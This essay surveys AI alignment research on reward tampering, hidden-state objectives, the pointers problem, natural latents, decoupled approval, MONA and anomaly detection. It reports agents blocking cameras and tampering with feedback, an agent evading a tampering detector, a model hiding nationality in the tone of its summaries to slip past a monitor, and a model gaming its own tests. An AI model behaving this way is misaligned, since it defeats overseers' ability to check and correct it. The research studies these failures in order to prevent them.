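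Existing AI systems have some of the parts needed for a belief-based reward. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that infer a latent state from their history and use it to predict reward. The reward still comes from the environment, so the predictor learns to forecast that signal. *Features as Rewards* (2026) comes closer by using *probes*, simple readouts of a language model's internal features, as a reward function for training a student model to make factually correct claims. The probes are fitted to labelled data, so they could still learn the labellers' mistakes.

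### Rewarding one exact history

Designers can avoid interpreting the agent's beliefs by defining the objective on its history. Everitt and colleagues prove in Claim 7 that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering. In their proof, the function rewards the agent only as long as it has done exactly what that policy would do, which is possible because a history includes every action the agent has taken. On the grid, this function rewards an agent that takes one step up, moves right and then stops.

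Claim 7 is consistent with the earlier result that no rule applied to a thermometer reading can rank a warm room above a cold one with the same reading, because a history includes actions as well as observations. A robot that turned on the radiator and a robot that moved a lamp under the thermometer may both read 21 °C, but they have different histories. A history-based score fails to distinguish between two states only when the same actions and observations can lead to both.

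The reward function on the grid is a counterexample to the literal statement that a safe target must be a function of hidden states. It takes no hidden variable as input, and an agent that maximises it has no reason to tape anything to its lens.

Such a counterexample is easy to construct, though. Byrnes cites an argument by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, that any behavior perfectly satisfies some set of preferences over entire histories. Vanessa Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, makes a similar point about rewards that can depend on the agent's history as well as the state. For any policy and any prior, one can easily construct such a reward that makes the policy optimal. So there is also a history-based reward that makes it optimal to cover the lens with fake diamonds. Claim 7 guarantees that a good function exists among these, but does not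 help designers find it.

Designers pick the function that rewards "up, right, stop" because they know where the diamond is and what happens when the agent pushes it. The condition that the policy "reliably performs the task" is also about diamonds rather than the agent's view of them. Everitt and colleagues point out that anyone who knew of such a policy could program it directly instead of training an agent. In practice, designers want a function that detects when the task is complete and leaves the agent to find an efficient way to do it. Such a function would also need protection, because it can't penalise the agent once the agent has replaced it.

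### Moving the hidden state into the prior

A more useful history-based objective begins with the intended goal V and averages over whatever the history leaves uncertain. Write s for the sequence of hidden states, h for the history and π for the agent's policy. The policy sees only the history, so the probability of s and h together splits into two factors:

P_π(s, h) = π(h) × μ(s, h).

The factor π(h) multiplies together the policy's probabilities for the actions in h. The factor μ(s, h) multiplies together the probabilities of the states and observations given those actions, according to a prior about how the world works. To find the probability of s given h, divide by the sum over all state sequences. The factor π(h) cancels:

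P(s | h) = μ(s, h) / Σₛ′ μ(s′, h).

What a history implies about the hidden states therefore depends on the prior but not on the policy. This makes it possible to define one utility function that serves for every policy:

U(h) = E[V | h] = Σₛ P(s | h) × V(s).

Averaging U over histories gives

E_π[U(h)] = Σₕ P_π(h) Σₛ P(s | h) V(s) = E_π[V(s)].

For a fixed prior, every policy has the same expected score under U as under V, so the same policies are best for both.

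Suppose the living room radiator works with probability 0.9. The room warms up if the radiator works and stays cold otherwise. Suppose also that a cold room still produces a reading of 21 °C one time in twenty, because someone has left a lamp near the thermometer.

| History | Probability under the plan | U(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the radiator, read 21 °C | 0.905 | 0.994 |
| Turn on the radiator, read something lower | 0.095 | 0 |
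| Move a lamp under the thermometer, read 21 °C | 1 | 0 |

The plan to use the radiator has an expected U of 0.905 × 0.994, or about 0.9, which is also the probability that the plan warms the room. The plan to move the lamp has an expected U of 0. An agent that maximises U therefore has no reason to move the lamp, even though U depends only on actions and readings.

The notation can therefore omit hidden states, but the numbers still depend on assumptions about them. The value 0.994 comes from assumptions about how often radiators fail and how often a stray lamp misleads the thermometer. Someone who thought the radiator worked only half the time would replace 0.994 with 0.952. Someone who believed that a lamp could heat the whole room would change the last entry from 0 to 1, and the robot would then move the lamp.

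The conversion also works in reverse, because any function of the history is also a function of the state if the state includes a record of everything the agent has done and observed. We can therefore learn little about an objective's safety from whether it is written over states or histories. Its safety depends on whether the scores it gives to histories follow what those histories imply about the room.

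Designers can't write out U history by history except in the smallest problems. A robot with three actions and a thermometer that shows whole degrees from 0 to 40 has 123 combinations of action and reading at each step. If it acts once a minute, a day has about 10³⁰⁰⁹ possible histories. Designers need a compact rule that gives sensible scores to histories they have never considered, and the obvious rule is to infer the state and then apply V. They could instead train a network on people's scores for sample histories, but those people would have to work out what had really happened in each one, and the network would learn their mistakes.

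A directly written U also mixes facts with values. If the designers learn that radiators fail more often than they thought, they can correct their model and leave V alone. With a table of U, they would have to change the score of every history that involves a radiator. Kosoy also notes that replacing a hidden reward with its expected value makes the reward function more complex, which could make a general-purpose learning algorithm much slower.

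The mathematics of history-based objectives is now fairly general. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from maximising a sum of rewards to maximising a utility function over whole histories. They prove that a best policy exists if the function is *continuous*, which means roughly that longer and longer beginnings of a history determine its utility ever more closely. In an example that shows why they need this condition, an agent can take a certain action once, at any time step t, for a reward of 1 − 1/t. It should act at some point, but waiting one more step always gives a higher reward, so it has no best policy. Continuity rules out such cases, but it does not distinguish objectives that require a warm room from objectives that a misleading thermometer would satisfy. Part of the paper's motivation is that alignment may need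 a utility function that users can specify, and users still have to choose that function.

### Goals whose success nobody observes

John Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave a group's names on a plaque that a spacecraft will carry out of the solar system. If the engraver left the names off, the people who paid would probably never find out. They would still care, and they would be unhappy to learn of it.

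An agent can plan for this goal. Suppose one engraver is 99% reliable and another is 60% reliable but produces beautiful photographs of finished plaques, regardless of what is on the spacecraft. If V is 1 when the names are on board and 0 otherwise, U is 0.99 for hiring the first engraver and 0.60 for hiring the second. A reward for attractive photographs would favour the second engraver, but an agent maximising U will hire the first even if it knows about the photographs, and it may also inspect the plaque before launch.

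After the launch, however, a belief state may lose information that the history contains. Everitt and colleagues point out that a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based one can, because a belief state only summarises the history. The plaque suggests that a reward based on a learned belief state may not capture every task that a history-based one can. Once the spacecraft has gone, the names affect nothing that the agent will ever observe, so training a network only to predict observations does not reward it for retaining whether they were there. A full probability distribution over states would still include them.

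Training is a bigger problem than planning. Kosoy gives a simple example with two hypotheses about which action earns reward. The agent can't make irreversible mistakes, but it also never receives an observation that helps it tell which hypothesis is correct. If the hypotheses are equally likely, every policy earns an average of ½ per step, while an agent that knew the truth would earn 1. The agent's regret therefore stays at ½ per step, however much experience it has.

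The conversion from V to U hides this failure. After it, both actions have an expected reward of ½, so the agent appears to have no regret, and a designer who looked only at U would conclude that there was nothing left to learn. As Kosoy explains, the conversion preserves expected utility but not regret, because the ideal agent used for comparison must now calculate its rewards as if it didn't know which hypothesis was true.

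Kosoy distinguishes goals like this from goals whose success merely goes unobserved. Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to a malaria charity to save someone's life in Africa. She will probably never see the result, but somebody could check it. If she instead cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence had no observable effects, nobody could check whether it existed.

To rule out goals of the second kind, Kosoy defines states by their observable consequences. Two *instrumental states* are the same if every policy would produce the same probabilities of future observations in both. A reward function on these states must be continuous and must treat a mixture of states as a lottery between them. Kosoy proves that for every such function there is an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the experiment's start. The agent doesn't have to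 run the experiment all the time, and often shouldn't.

In Kosoy's illustration, Clippy, an imaginary agent that wants paperclips, pulls levers to operate machinery inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. Clippy should therefore look occasionally to learn how the levers work and otherwise keep the shutter closed, which means it never sees most of the paperclips that count toward its goal. In another example, a robot sorts gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It can see every ball, but it has to weigh some to find out what earns reward.

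This definition largely replaces hidden variables with observations, but they include observations that the agent could make and never does. It also excludes some goals that people might have. For example, the Alignment Research Center imagined tiny machines that fake a room. If the machines never make a mistake, the real room and the faked one are the same instrumental state, so no reward function of Kosoy's kind can assign the real one a higher reward.

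An agent's own destruction causes a similar difficulty. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot that can save someone from assassins only by blocking bullets with its body. If the agent receives one special observation forever after its death, all deaths count as the same instrumental state and earn the same reward, whether or not the person survived. Wyeth and Hutter's framework can assign a utility to a history that stops, so a designer could give a high utility to a history that ends with the robot in the line of fire. To choose that utility, the designer would have to estimate how likely the person was to survive.

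## Whose model the hidden variables belong to

The conversion from V to U assumed that the goal and the prior describe the world with the same hidden states. But people state their goals in terms of warm rooms, healthy patients and happy children, which are variables in their world models, and the model a machine learns from its data is different. The machine could track the motion of every air molecule and predict the thermometer's readings perfectly without a variable for warmth.

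Designers who want an objective over hidden states have to specify which states in the agent's model correspond to what people mean. Hibbard concedes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the designers' description of an object may match nothing in the agent's learned model. The agent then fails or keeps searching for something that fits the description.

### Utility as a function of unobserved variables

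Wentworth set this problem out formally in *The Pointers Problem*, using an idealised agent in place of a person. The agent's world model is a causal diagram of variables X = (X₁, X₂, …), and the agent chooses the action A with the highest value of

E[u(X) | do(A)].

Here u is the utility function, and do(A) means that the agent takes the action by intervention, so only the action's effects count. The expectation uses the probabilities in the agent's own model. Most of the variables in X are not observations. A person's eyes receive light, and the person infers from it that there are trees, cars and other people. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video.

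The utility function can also depend on variables that the agent never estimates. Suppose u is a sum, f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + …, and a decision affects only X₃. The agent can then compare its options by f₃(X₃) alone. Similarly, a person can care about the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about them. This limits what a machine can learn about people's values from their behavior. Someone who cares a great deal about the stranger and someone who doesn't care at all will behave identically if nothing they do affects the stranger.

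The agent can only act on its estimate of u, but it wants u itself to be high, just as the people who paid for the spacecraft plaque wanted their names on it whether or not they ever found out. A machine that maximised the person's estimate could hide bad news from them, as in the example of ranking pictures. So the machine should aim at u itself, but the inputs to u are variables in the person's model, and the machine needs to know what they refer to.

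Wentworth's pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the variables in the agent's model, and to define "correspond" precisely enough for a machine to use. Some variables clearly have a counterpart. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different world model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others. The concept of a perpetual motion machine almost certainly has no counterpart.

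### Ghosts and depression

Wentworth's main example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with a false belief that they are. What should a machine do for this person if there are no ghosts?

The machine can use the person's model, in which the utility function makes sense, but that model may predict the world badly. The machine's own model is more accurate, but a term in the utility function such as "the happiness of ghosts" may be undefined in it. Improving the machine's model doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from the person's model, which the designers did not choose.

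An obvious reply is that if there are no ghosts, nobody needs to make them happy. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski agrees that the original example invites this reply, and strengthens it in a 2021 follow-up to Wentworth's essay. Imagine a society where people explain most of their morality, including honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives, as ways of keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, they could react in at least three ways:

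- They could drop the explanation and keep the morality.
- They could drop everything they had justified by ghosts, and keep only pleasures such as beauty and dancing.
- They could try to work out which of these values they would have held anyway, and keep those.

Even a perfect prediction of their reaction would not settle what a machine should do, because these people would not trust their first reaction and would want time and help to think it through. One reader of Demski's essay objected that few of a person's values depend on ghosts in this way, so someone who stopped believing in ghosts would still protect their family. That is probably true of most people who believe in ghosts, but the same problem can arise with beliefs that are not superstitions.

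Demski's other example is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. A machine might model all of these problems in detail and have no variable for depression. It should not then convince people that depression has been cured or conclude that there is nothing to treat, and it would do a poor job if it used the cruder human model. People who want to end depression are referring to something real, even if their model divides it up wrongly.

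Formal work on human feedback can easily assume this difficulty away. Lang and Forré's model describes a person's view of the world as a set of feature strengths, which they call the person's ontology. Each strength has a value for any course of events, even if the person could not compute it, so every feature the person cares about has a definite meaning in every possible world, including worlds without ghosts.

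### Carrying a goal into a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an earlier version of the problem that involves only one agent. The agent replaces its world model with a better one, and its goal is then no longer well defined. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

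An agent whose goal is defined on its observations avoids this crisis, because the observations it can receive are the same whichever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this solution because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that people want. So designers who move the objective from observations to hidden states remove a motive for tampering, but they also give up the one input that does not depend on a model.

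De Blanc's method translates the utility function. Let O₀ be the old set of states, O₁ the new set, and U the utility function on O₀. A map φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, written U ∘ φ. To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other:

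1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and also compare what the two models predict the agent will sense.

A search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch. De Blanc tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the map the program found, with the resulting utilities for de Blanc's goal and for an invented goal that values the four old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

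| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the old cells are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For de Blanc's goal, the result is what most people would expect, with the agent standing at the right end of the longer corridor. The right translation of the invented goal is less clear. In the old model, each step to the right was worth 1. After translation, the two middle steps are worth 0.5 each and the outer ones are still worth 1. An agent that cared about distance along the corridor would presumably want four equal steps of 0.75. The two models don't contain the information needed to choose between these translations, because the choice depends on why the agent valued the cells.

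The translation is also imperfect. If the agent moves right from cell 3, it arrives in cell 4, but a prediction made through the old model gives that outcome a probability of only about 36% and gives the right end about 50%. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and actions. The program found several different solutions, and the published map was the best in ten runs.

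### One fixed ontology for every hypothesis

In a review of Wentworth's essay, Kosoy pointed out the similarity to de Blanc's problem and proposed arranging the translations in advance. In Kosoy's view, a person has a prior over many possible world models, rather than one fixed model, and a utility function that applies to all of them.

Kosoy's formal model starts with an *ontological model*, which has a set of states S_ont and a reward function r on those states. Each hypothesis in the prior has its own, usually more detailed, set of states S and an interpretation map ι from S to S_ont. The map has to be consistent with how states change in both the hypothesis and the ontological model. The reward for a state s in S is r(ι(s)).

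In the living-room example, the ontological model might contain only "warm" and "cold". One hypothesis might treat heat as a fluid that flows between objects, and another as the motion of molecules. Each must include a rule for which of its states count as warm. If the evidence then favours the molecular hypothesis, the agent already has the rule it needs to apply its goal. The reward r(ι(s)) has the same form as de Blanc's U ∘ φ, but the agent never has to construct the map during an ontological crisis.

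The ontological model has to fit many possible worlds, so Kosoy lets it allow a set of probability distributions instead of just one. But the model can never change, and every hypothesis has to fit it. If its only states were "ghosts happy" and "ghosts unhappy", a hypothesis without ghosts would have to count every state of the world as one or the other, or be left out of the prior. So the designers must allow from the start for the possibility that there are no ghosts. Kosoy also leaves open what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations.

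### Using the person's beliefs as well

In his reply to Wentworth, Demski questions whether a machine should combine a person's utility function with its own beliefs. If the machine believed that the moon was made of blue cheese, the person would have good reason to distrust its plans, even if it had their utility function exactly right. Demski proposes that the machine also start from the person's prior.

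A machine that reasons from a person's prior could share the person's mistakes. Demski answers that any evidence that would convince the person to trust the machine's own model would also convince such a machine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine is certain a new treatment relieves depression, a benefit worth 1. The person thinks there is a 30% chance that the machine's model is right and a 70% chance that the treatment would do harm worth −1. The treatment is then worth 1 by the machine's beliefs and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 by the person's, so a machine that used the person's prior would not give it yet.

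Now suppose the machine's model correctly predicts ten test results, giving each a probability of 0.9, while the person's alternative view gave each a probability of 0.5. Starting from the person's prior, the probability that the machine's model is right rises from 30% to over 99%. The treatment is then worth about 0.99, and the machine would give it. It has lost some time but done nothing the person had reason to object to.

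Demski uses "the person's prior" to mean the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, which may be very different from those they show in practice. The same standard applies to ghosts. People have experience of losing faith in things they valued, and they have views about good and bad ways to respond. Demski wants the machine to learn those views instead of applying a translation rule that its designers chose. Wentworth agrees that some cases need this, but thinks a general method for matching variables probably exists. Such a method would have to report an error when a variable has no counterpart, rather than return the nearest wrong answer.

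The 2021 essay by Demski also describes what it would mean for a machine to track a variable that it doesn't have. The person should believe that the machine's estimates are reliably correlated with the true value. Correlation with the person's own estimates is not enough, since a human simulator would achieve that too. People already make judgements of this kind about each other. For example, someone who knows little about depression could reasonably trust a psychiatrist who won a Nobel Prize for research on it more than they trust themselves, even if they can't follow how the psychiatrist's theory divides up the condition.

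Kosoy accepts that the machine should use the person's prior, but asks how a machine with the same prior and goal could do any better if the person already acts almost optimally given that prior. Kosoy answers that the machine has different observations and actions, and that these can include using a powerful computer. The harder practical problem is that nobody knows how to obtain the prior that people would endorse on reflection. If a machine learned it from human ratings, the errors in those ratings would again affect the result.

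### Whether ordinary language is enough

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that the variables would be hard to find. A very capable system will probably understand what people mean by their words, and even what a wiser version of them would want the words to refer to. If so, people can pick out the right variables in its model by speaking to it.

Wentworth replied that a system can know what someone means without being trained to act on it. Suppose a system learns to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it if the system designs a fusion generator. The system may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. Even if the system understands what the person meant, its designers still need a training signal that depends on that meaning.

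Ngo answered that this was a different problem. If a person and an alien discuss happiness until they agree completely on what the word refers to, and the alien still doesn't care about human happiness, then the alien understands the word and lacks only the motivation. Ngo added that if a pointer also had to supply the motivation, what counts as good enough would depend on the listener. A clear sentence would be enough for an alien that obeys instructions, while one that learns only from rewards would need labelled examples, and another might need brain surgery. Ngo argued that if the pointers problem includes all of this, it is nearly all of alignment.

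Wentworth accepted that there is more to alignment than pointers, but argued that each of Ngo's aliens poses the same difficulty. The sentence, the examples or the surgery must pick out the intended thing and nothing else. Knowing that the right variable exists somewhere in the system is not enough for the designers to identify it. They also cannot reward the system directly for that variable if it is hidden from them, as sunshine was in Friedl and colleagues' weather example.

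The two sides disagree partly about what to call the problem, but the distinction matters in practice. Ngo's prediction about understanding has held up well, because current language models rarely misunderstand what ordinary requests refer to. Wentworth's point about training has held up too. The late o3 checkpoint described earlier kept or broke its promises to a supervisor depending on what it believed its grader rewarded, and misunderstanding the word "promise" would not explain this. Language is also less reliable for new ideas than for familiar ones. Another participant in the exchange suggested that a machine's concept of a fusion generator might cover only the most efficient way to produce fusion, while a person's includes safety.

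### When two models must share a variable

Recent theory has made the most progress on whether the machine's model contains the person's variables at all. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its hidden variable is a function of another agent's hidden variables, whatever those are. They assume that the two agents make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's hidden variables fully explain the connection between the two parts.

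Take the air in the left and right halves of the living room as X₁ and X₂. The temperature meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: for someone who knows the temperature, the details of the air on the left give no further information about the air on the right.
- *Redundancy*: either half is enough to work out the temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. They prove that if the person's variable is a natural latent, the machine's hidden variables must determine it. Any information the two halves share must be contained in whatever explains their connection, and the temperature can be read from both halves. So a machine that tracks molecules and has no variable for temperature still has all the information needed to calculate it.

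They also prove the converse. The machine's hidden variable could in principle be a complete copy of the left half or of the right half, since either would explain the connection between them. So any variable that the machine's model is certain to determine must be recoverable from each half alone.

The results also hold approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two majority results nearly always match, unless the coin is almost fair. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority result, compared with 1 bit for a completely unpredictable flip.

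For natural latents, this resolves Wentworth's dilemma, because the machine can use its own model without the person's variable becoming undefined. The two agents only have to agree about X₁ and X₂, so the person can be wrong about much else. But natural latents don't always exist. Depression, as Demski describes it, probably isn't one, because no single symptom identifies it and symptoms that cause each other remain connected even in people known to be depressed. Facts are also more likely to meet the redundancy condition if they leave plenty of evidence in more than one place, but the most worrying hidden facts are those that leave very little. The theorem proves only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and training a reporter to be a direct translator is a task of the same kind.

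Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains a related theory by Sam Eisenstat. The theory can be pictured as an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, which stand for hidden variables. Each notebook is labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk has to fetch every notebook labelled with any of them. Giving the mathematics shared by fluid mechanics and population dynamics its own notebook helps keep the pile small. Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organising the same information must use roughly corresponding notebooks. Demski notes that nearly perfect organisation isn't always possible, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) explains that both theories are attempts to derive shared abstract concepts from a few variables that the agents are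 assumed to agree on already, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that only one to ten people work in this field full time. The field has concentrated on easy cases. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that work on natural latents relies on examples such as gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely deals with friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes a standard set of test cases, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but doesn't yet work through them.

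One reader suggested honesty as a harder case, and doubted that the concept would mean much to a system far more capable than people. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, yet few people would call it dishonest, perhaps because they don't regard ants as partners in communication. Another reader replied that the word "honesty" already includes a judgement that the behaviour is good. If so, two agents could agree on every prediction about who will say what to whom and still disagree about which statements are honest, and a theorem that starts from shared predictions would not resolve that disagreement.

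*The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes* (Zarncke, 2026) compares the field's research programmes with its unsolved problems. Zarncke counts the pointers problem as part of learning human values, and notes that methods that infer a person's goals from their behaviour inherit it. Zarncke found little work on whether a system's values would still apply to the right people and things after its model changed, or on whether a goal would survive when a world model was rebuilt. The second question is close to the one de Blanc asked in 2011. Zarncke warns that some of these gaps may come from differences in terminology or mistakes in the classification, and revised the survey within weeks in response to readers' criticisms.

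## Proposals that try to do without a hidden-state target

The strongest version of the argument is that every reduction of alignment needs a hidden-state target. A single proposal that was safe and useful without one would refute it. Some candidates keep the signal but limit what an agent can gain by corrupting it. Others look for good readings that have suspicious causes, or treat the reward as evidence about what people want.

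### Rating actions instead of outcomes

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* as an alternative to agents that maximise their total future reward. An overseer rates each action, taking its likely long-term effects into account, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer would rate the household robot for turning on the radiator, whatever the thermometer showed an hour later.

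An action might still corrupt the rating on its way to the agent. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates the action an agent takes from the action it learns about. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, the *query*. The agent then uses the rating only to raise or lower the query's probability.

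Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot turns on the radiator half the time and knocks the rating device the other half. Turning on the radiator deserves a rating of 1 and knocking the device deserves 0, but each knock adds 10 to the next rating.

| | Average rating received for the radiator | Average rating received for the knock |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer rates the action taken | 1 | 10 |
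| The overseer rates an independent query | 6 | 5 |
| Independent query, but a knock raises only ratings of knocking | 1 | 5 |

With an independent query, the knocks add an average of 5 to both ratings, so the radiator keeps its lead of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove a general version of this for a policy gradient method. If the corruption adds the same amount whatever the query, the average update is the same as it would be without corruption. The proof works because the probabilities of all possible queries sum to one, so raising every rating equally has no average effect on those probabilities.

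The last row breaks this condition. In that row, the robot learns to knock the device if it already does so more than 10% of the time, and to stop if it does so less often. Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect a weaker guarantee might hold when such self-serving actions are rare enough.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks stored the feedback. The agent could push the blocks. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a room containing a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

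| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
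| True rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that about 6% of episodes involve accidental collisions with the blocks. Most of the improvement over standard training came from approval alone. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered when they came across blocks on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of this tampering.

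The detector caught every tampering episode by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval did not need the overseer to recognise tampering.

Decoupled approval still needs an overseer who can recognise good actions. In the experiment, the ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, and the theory assumes that the overseer knows the environment well enough to rate actions accurately. A human overseer would have to predict the hidden effects of every queried action, even those the agent never carries out. Decoupling protects the rating on its way to the agent, but an overseer can still approve an arms sale without foreseeing that it will lead to a massacre.

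### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted overseers

*MONA* applies a similar idea to tasks where cheating takes several steps. At step i, an ordinary agent maximises its immediate reward plus all the later rewards it expects. A MONA agent maximises only

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step.

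One experiment tests for sensor tampering. An agent on a grid is meant to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in, but the agent can push one block in front of the camera and then put both into the hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. If the intended plan takes 10 steps and the tampering plan takes 30 (invented figures), the total rewards are 0.90 and 1.70. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

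The experimenters then added random errors to the approval. With large errors, the fully short-sighted agent often failed at the task and needed a longer planning horizon to do well. Longer horizons also made the agent more likely to block the camera, but even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without tampering. A poor overseer therefore made the agent less useful without giving it a motive to disable the camera.

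The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed those tests but failed better, held-out ones. With MONA, the model earned less training reward but did better on the held-out tests. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward for the program could reinforce the choice of tests.

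In the remaining experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary. The experimenters built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described one Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but was more doubtful about identical finances when the applicant was English. Its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

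The overseer has to give approval without seeing the results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the experimenters let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as approval for the summary. The coded summaries came back, because the model could now earn approval by influencing the frozen copy. Forecasts from other people can cause the same problem. In an example from *MONA*, traders in a prediction market notice the hidden code and correctly forecast a high score, which leads the overseer to approve the summary.

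This requirement makes agents less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who had to approve that move in advance would probably have rejected it. MONA agents can still outperform people, since judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, but they miss good strategies that nobody can recognise beforehand. In early 2025, *MONA* did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, because those systems' failures were still fairly easy to detect and did limited harm.

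MONA reduces the problem of cheating over many steps to the problem of cheating in a single step. An agent can still cheat in one step by hard-coding the expected test outputs or flattering the rater. It also still has an incentive to make the overseer believe that its action will turn out well. Designers can choose steps small enough for people to judge, or strengthen the overseer through methods such as amplification and debate. For larger steps, the overseer has to work out hidden consequences, so the hidden-state target moves from the agent's objective into the overseer's judgement.

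### Copying people

Imitation does without a score for outcomes. In *behavioural cloning*, a system learns to give a high probability to the action that a demonstrator took in each situation. Training minimises the average of

−log π(a | s),

where a is the demonstrator's action in situation s and π(a | s) is the probability that the system gives it. Nothing that happens after the action enters this formula, so the system can't improve its score by changing a later reading. Designers also have records of the target itself, namely what the person did. The demonstrator may have been trying to warm a room, but nobody has to define warmth for the machine.

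Wentworth exempts imitation of humans from the argument because Premise 1, that the intended goal is a function of the hidden state, is false if designers want only a system that acts as a person would. The claim about every reduction is therefore false if imitation counts as a reduction.

In Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting task, imitating demonstrations worked well, with an average return of 14.0 and tampering in 8% of episodes. The demonstrations reached the learner through a channel it could not affect. Performance was much worse when they passed through the movable blocks, though the researchers attribute this largely to how they built the blocks. A system that learns while acting might also influence the demonstrator, which would restore a path from its actions to its training signal.

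Imitation also gives up a lot of capability. The SmartVault is too complicated for a person to operate, so nobody can demonstrate how to run it. An imitator copies its demonstrators' mistakes, which seems to be how language models picked up some of their tendency to flatter. Imitation penalises a wrong action by its probability rather than its consequences, so an unimportant difference can count as much as a disastrous one. With approval, an overseer can make the ratings differ more for the choices that matter most.

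### Good readings with unusual causes

A vault owner who can't define "the diamond is safe" might still notice when a reassuring picture has an unusual cause. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection* in 2022 to detect such causes. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, designers start with many cases in which the camera shows a diamond and nobody has tampered with anything. They look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal calculations produce those pictures, which might involve representing light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new plan that leads to a good picture, they check whether the same explanation still holds. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two camera frames, the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms has changed, even though the picture looks the same.

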